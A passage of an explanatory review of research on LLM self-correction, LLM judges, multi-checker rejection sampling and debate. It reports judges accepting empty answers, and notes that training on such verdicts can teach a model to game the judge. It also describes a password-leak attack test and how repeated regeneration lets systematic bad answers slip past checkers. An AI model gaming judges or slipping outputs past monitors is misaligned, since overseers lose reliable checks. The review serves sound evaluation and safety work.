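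Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula that explains why accurate models have the most to lose. If $A$ is the share of first answers that are right, $R$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and $H$ the share of right answers that it spoils, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-A)R - AH$$

Llama-3.1-8B at first got 17.4% of a set of maths problems right. Revision repaired 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19.1% of its right ones, raising its accuracy to 43.0%. If a model were right 99.9% of the time, and revision repaired 35% of its errors but spoiled only 1% of its right answers, its error rate would rise from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

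Whether such a model has become more dangerous depends on how many of the new errors are severe. Revision could still be worthwhile if it fixed catastrophic errors and introduced only minor ones. Zhang's framework can weight harmful changes differently, but the experiments treated all errors alike. Across 29 open models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on reading comprehension, 10 of 28 on school maths and 9 of 26 on cause and effect. Operators therefore have to test self-correction on the particular model and task.

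Part of the problem is that models correct fewer mistakes in their own text than in a user's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) inserted the same mistake, such as 1 + 1 = 3, into either a user's message or the model's own unfinished answer. Fourteen models without reasoning training had an average "blind spot" of 64.5%, meaning that a model that corrected 80 of 100 mistakes from a user would correct only about 28 of the same mistakes in its own answer. Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models were often able to correct the mistake but didn't do so without that cue.

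Tsui traced the blind spot to training examples, which mostly contain polished answers. Examples written by reasoning models contain many more corrections, and the reasoning models Tsui tested had little or no blind spot. The main change since Huang and colleagues' study is that reasoning models often correct themselves before they reply, without a separate request.

Asking a model to check its finished answer helps less if it already checked itself while writing it. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families. The models that already checked themselves gained almost nothing from a second check. In the Qwen families, reasoning training even made models more likely to accept their own wrong answers, probably because they had already missed the remaining errors once.

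*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) offers a similar explanation. GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model, perhaps because the errors the stronger model still made were harder to correct. This is only a hypothesis because the paper compared so few models.

Some evidence on self-correction is positive. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports significant gains, especially on complex tasks, and steadier results from methods that used outside sources. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) suggests that outside sources help by giving the model new information, such as a failed test or a retrieved document. Without new information, a model asked to reconsider produces a revision that behaves much like a fresh attempt.

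### Judges that prefer familiar answers

Giving the answer to a separate judge avoids the blind spot that Tsui found, because the judge receives the mistake as someone else's text. This may catch only a few more errors. When Tsui showed models their own real mistakes as if a user had written them, the models caught 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognise the rest.

A judge from a different model family is usually a better choice. Lu and colleagues found that checking across families gave larger gains than checking within one, and that judges accepted more wrong answers when the solutions resembled their own. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that a larger judge sometimes brought no benefit when the answers came from a strong model or when the problems were extremely easy or hard.

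When judges score answers for quality, many also favour their own writing. Compared with other judges' ratings, this bias ranged from −38% to +90% across the models in *UDA* (2025), so some models underrated themselves. A judge that gives its own answer a high score isn't necessarily biased, because the answer may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's score with a trusted rating of the same answer. If the judge gives its own answer 9 and the trusted rating is 7, only the extra 2 points count as bias. The preference may also extend to other models, since studies reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges favour models from their own family and models that behave like them.

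These studies measured which answers judges prefer. A judge that prefers a familiar style could miss a dangerous mistake in a well-written answer, but none of the studies measured how often this happens. As the previous section described, judges that share a model's mistakes also overrate its accuracy.

Some models used as judges accept answers with no content. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic grading, describes tests in which the "answer" was only a single symbol or a stock phrase for introducing reasoning. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. The two OpenAI models did much better than the two open ones, but 6% is still a high rate for accepting empty answers.

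Ordinary users rarely send empty answers, but the weakness matters more when developers use a judge's verdicts as rewards, because training can then teach a model to produce whatever the judge accepts. A stricter judge can also reject many correct answers. One specialised maths judge in the review accepted only 2.0% of a set of artificially corrupted answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

### Trying again until the checkers approve

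Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, combine checking with fresh attempts. In their method, repeated checking with regeneration, a model writes an answer and $n$ copies of a checker judge it separately. If at least $k$ of them approve, the system delivers the answer. Otherwise it discards the answer and the model writes a new one. If each checker approves a bad answer with probability $a$, that answer passes with probability

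$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}a^i(1-a)^{n-i}$$

The first test used a single maths problem. GPT-4o-mini usually solved it, but often gave in when a scripted user then insisted on a wrong answer. In the second test, a customer service bot running on GPT-3.5 had to keep a password secret from a user who tried to trick it. Both tests used six checkers and continued until the system had accepted 1,000 answers.

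| | Maths problem | Password |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers in a sample without checks | 62 of 100 | 11 of 50 |
| Bad answers one checker approved | 20.6% | 18.4% |
| Good answers one checker approved | 72.9% | 95.3% |
| Bad answers among the 1,000 accepted | 15.6% | 3.2% |

Checking clearly reduced both failures. Leaking an administrator's password can do severe harm, so the second test comes closer to measuring a serious failure than most research on checkers does. But it used one attack on an old model that failed often, so it is weak evidence about failures that occur once in 100,000 uses.

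The improvement was also somewhat smaller than it appears in the table. During the password test, 168 of the model's 1,137 answers leaked something. That is 15%, compared with 22% in the earlier sample, so checking reduced leaks nearly fivefold rather than sevenfold. The checkers let through 32 of the 168 leaks, or 19%.

Watts and Sokol give the threshold as four approvals out of six, but this doesn't match their predictions. Their simpler estimate, which treats all bad answers as equally easy to catch, predicted failure rates of 15.5% and 2.2%. The formula gives those figures only if three approvals are enough. With four, it gives about 3.7% and 0.4%. The reported results therefore probably come from a three-approval rule, and a stricter rule might have done better. Even with three approvals, only about 8% of leaks should have passed if all were equally easy to catch, so some leaks probably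 fooled most of the checkers.

Watts and Sokol extrapolate from their samples to estimate that the method could reduce failures to one in a trillion, at 109 times the cost of an unchecked answer for the maths problem and 160 times for the password. They prove that failures can fall this quickly if the answer that checkers are most likely to approve is a safe one. They acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this condition when there are a huge number of possible answers. By the rule of three, confirming the estimate would take about three trillion runs without a failure.

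Generating a new answer after each rejection also undermines the check when a failure is systematic. Suppose a model gives a bad answer to a certain prompt every time, and the checkers together have a 10% chance of accepting each attempt. After ten attempts, the chance that a bad answer has passed is 65%, and a system that keeps trying until something passes will eventually deliver one. To avoid this, an operator can limit the number of attempts and then hand the task to a person.

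### Critique and debate

Besides accepting or rejecting an answer, a checker can write a critique saying what it thinks is wrong, which the first model uses to revise the answer. A specific objection, such as "this command also deletes the backups", gives a person or a program something definite to verify. But the critic has to find the mistake first, and Zhang points out that a model may be unable to find a mistake that it could fix if shown where it was.

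Debate extends critique to several models. Each model answers the question, reads the others' answers and reasoning, then keeps or changes its own answer. After a few rounds, the system takes the most common final answer. Three models debating for three rounds produce nine answers, so a fair comparison is a vote among nine separate answers. When Huang and colleagues made this comparison with GPT-3.5 on school maths, debate scored 83.0% and voting 88.2%.

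Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, repeated it with 23 open models, using 100 questions for each task:

| Task | One model | Debate | Vote among nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School maths problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate did better than a single model but no better than a vote without discussion, and it used 3.4 times as many tokens because the models repeatedly reread one another's answers. Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange. Changes from wrong to right answers were about twice as common as changes from right to wrong. When the debaters were different models, debate scored about one percentage point lower than a vote among the same models.

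Ferreira and colleagues also found a technical fault that can make debate look worse than it is. In long debates, the text filled the space the software reserved for it, and some models returned empty answers, which were counted as wrong. In one comparison, debate trailed voting by 1.84 points before the researchers fixed this, and the gap was 0.06 points afterwards.

Discussion can also spread a mistake. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, studied teams of identical small models and found that members adopted the majority's answer up to 85.5% of the time. Other members' reasoning also led some models to abandon correct answers. Models that reviewed their own answers separately did at least as well and used fewer tokens.

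Several other studies also found that most of debate's benefit comes from having more answers. *Debate or Vote* (2025) reached this conclusion after comparing debate with voting on a range of tests. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), debate beat voting only slightly, with many gains and losses cancelling out. The clearest exception is *MADIAVE* (2025), in which GPT-4o had to work out product details that were only implied. With ten calls each, debate scored 87.9% and voting 86.7%. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, by Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, also reaches a more favourable conclusion about methods that combine several models, based on two reasoning benchmarks.

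These comparisons all measure average accuracy, so a tie between debate and voting doesn't show that they prevent severe errors equally well. In a debate, one critic that flags a command that would delete the backups could prevent a disaster, even if a vote would have approved the command. A confident majority could also lead that critic to withdraw its objection. To find out which happens more often, researchers would have to count severe errors before and after the discussion.

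### Why reported gains often fail to carry over

If one of these methods works well with one model or task, it may not work well with another. Jerge and Evans (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Inference-Time Methods for Improving LLM Reliability*, reviewed earlier tests of such methods and found that the models and benchmarks varied greatly, which makes the results hard to compare. They then tested six methods themselves, including debate, voting among one model's answers, and step-by-step reasoning.

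Their paper appeared in Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR). Its web page, uvasrg's *TMLR*, shows that each of the six methods lowered accuracy on at least one benchmark. Only two benchmarks, school maths and merging documents, improved on average with all six. Methods that greatly helped weaker models often did nothing for better ones.

Zhang's formula would predict this, since a better model makes fewer errors that can be corrected and gives more right answers that can be changed to wrong ones. It is also a reason for caution about the debate results, most of which come from small models. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models because the strongest ones make too few errors on standard tests to show a difference. That makes the experiment practical, but the operators who most need to prevent rare severe errors often use the strongest models.

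Jerge and Evans also measured accuracy, so their study can't show whether a method that lowers the average score might still prevent the worst errors. A cautious checker could do both by rejecting many good answers along with a few disastrous ones.

### Measuring what a checker misses

An operator can estimate what share of severe errors a checker would miss by showing it severe errors the first model has actually made. Han stresses that these must be the model's own errors, because a checker may easily spot planted mistakes and still miss the kind this model tends to make. If the checker catches all of 300 such errors, the rule of three puts its miss rate below about 1%. But if severe errors occur in 1 output in 1,000, finding 300 of them takes about 300,000 outputs, and someone has to recognise them without that checker's help.

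The operator can also show each error to the checker twice to measure how much a second check of the same kind would add. Suppose the checker misses 10% of the errors each time. If it misses only 1% of them both times, its misses are random and the second check is very useful. If it misses 8% of them both times, the second check would catch only a fifth of what the first one missed, and the operator should look for a different kind of checker.
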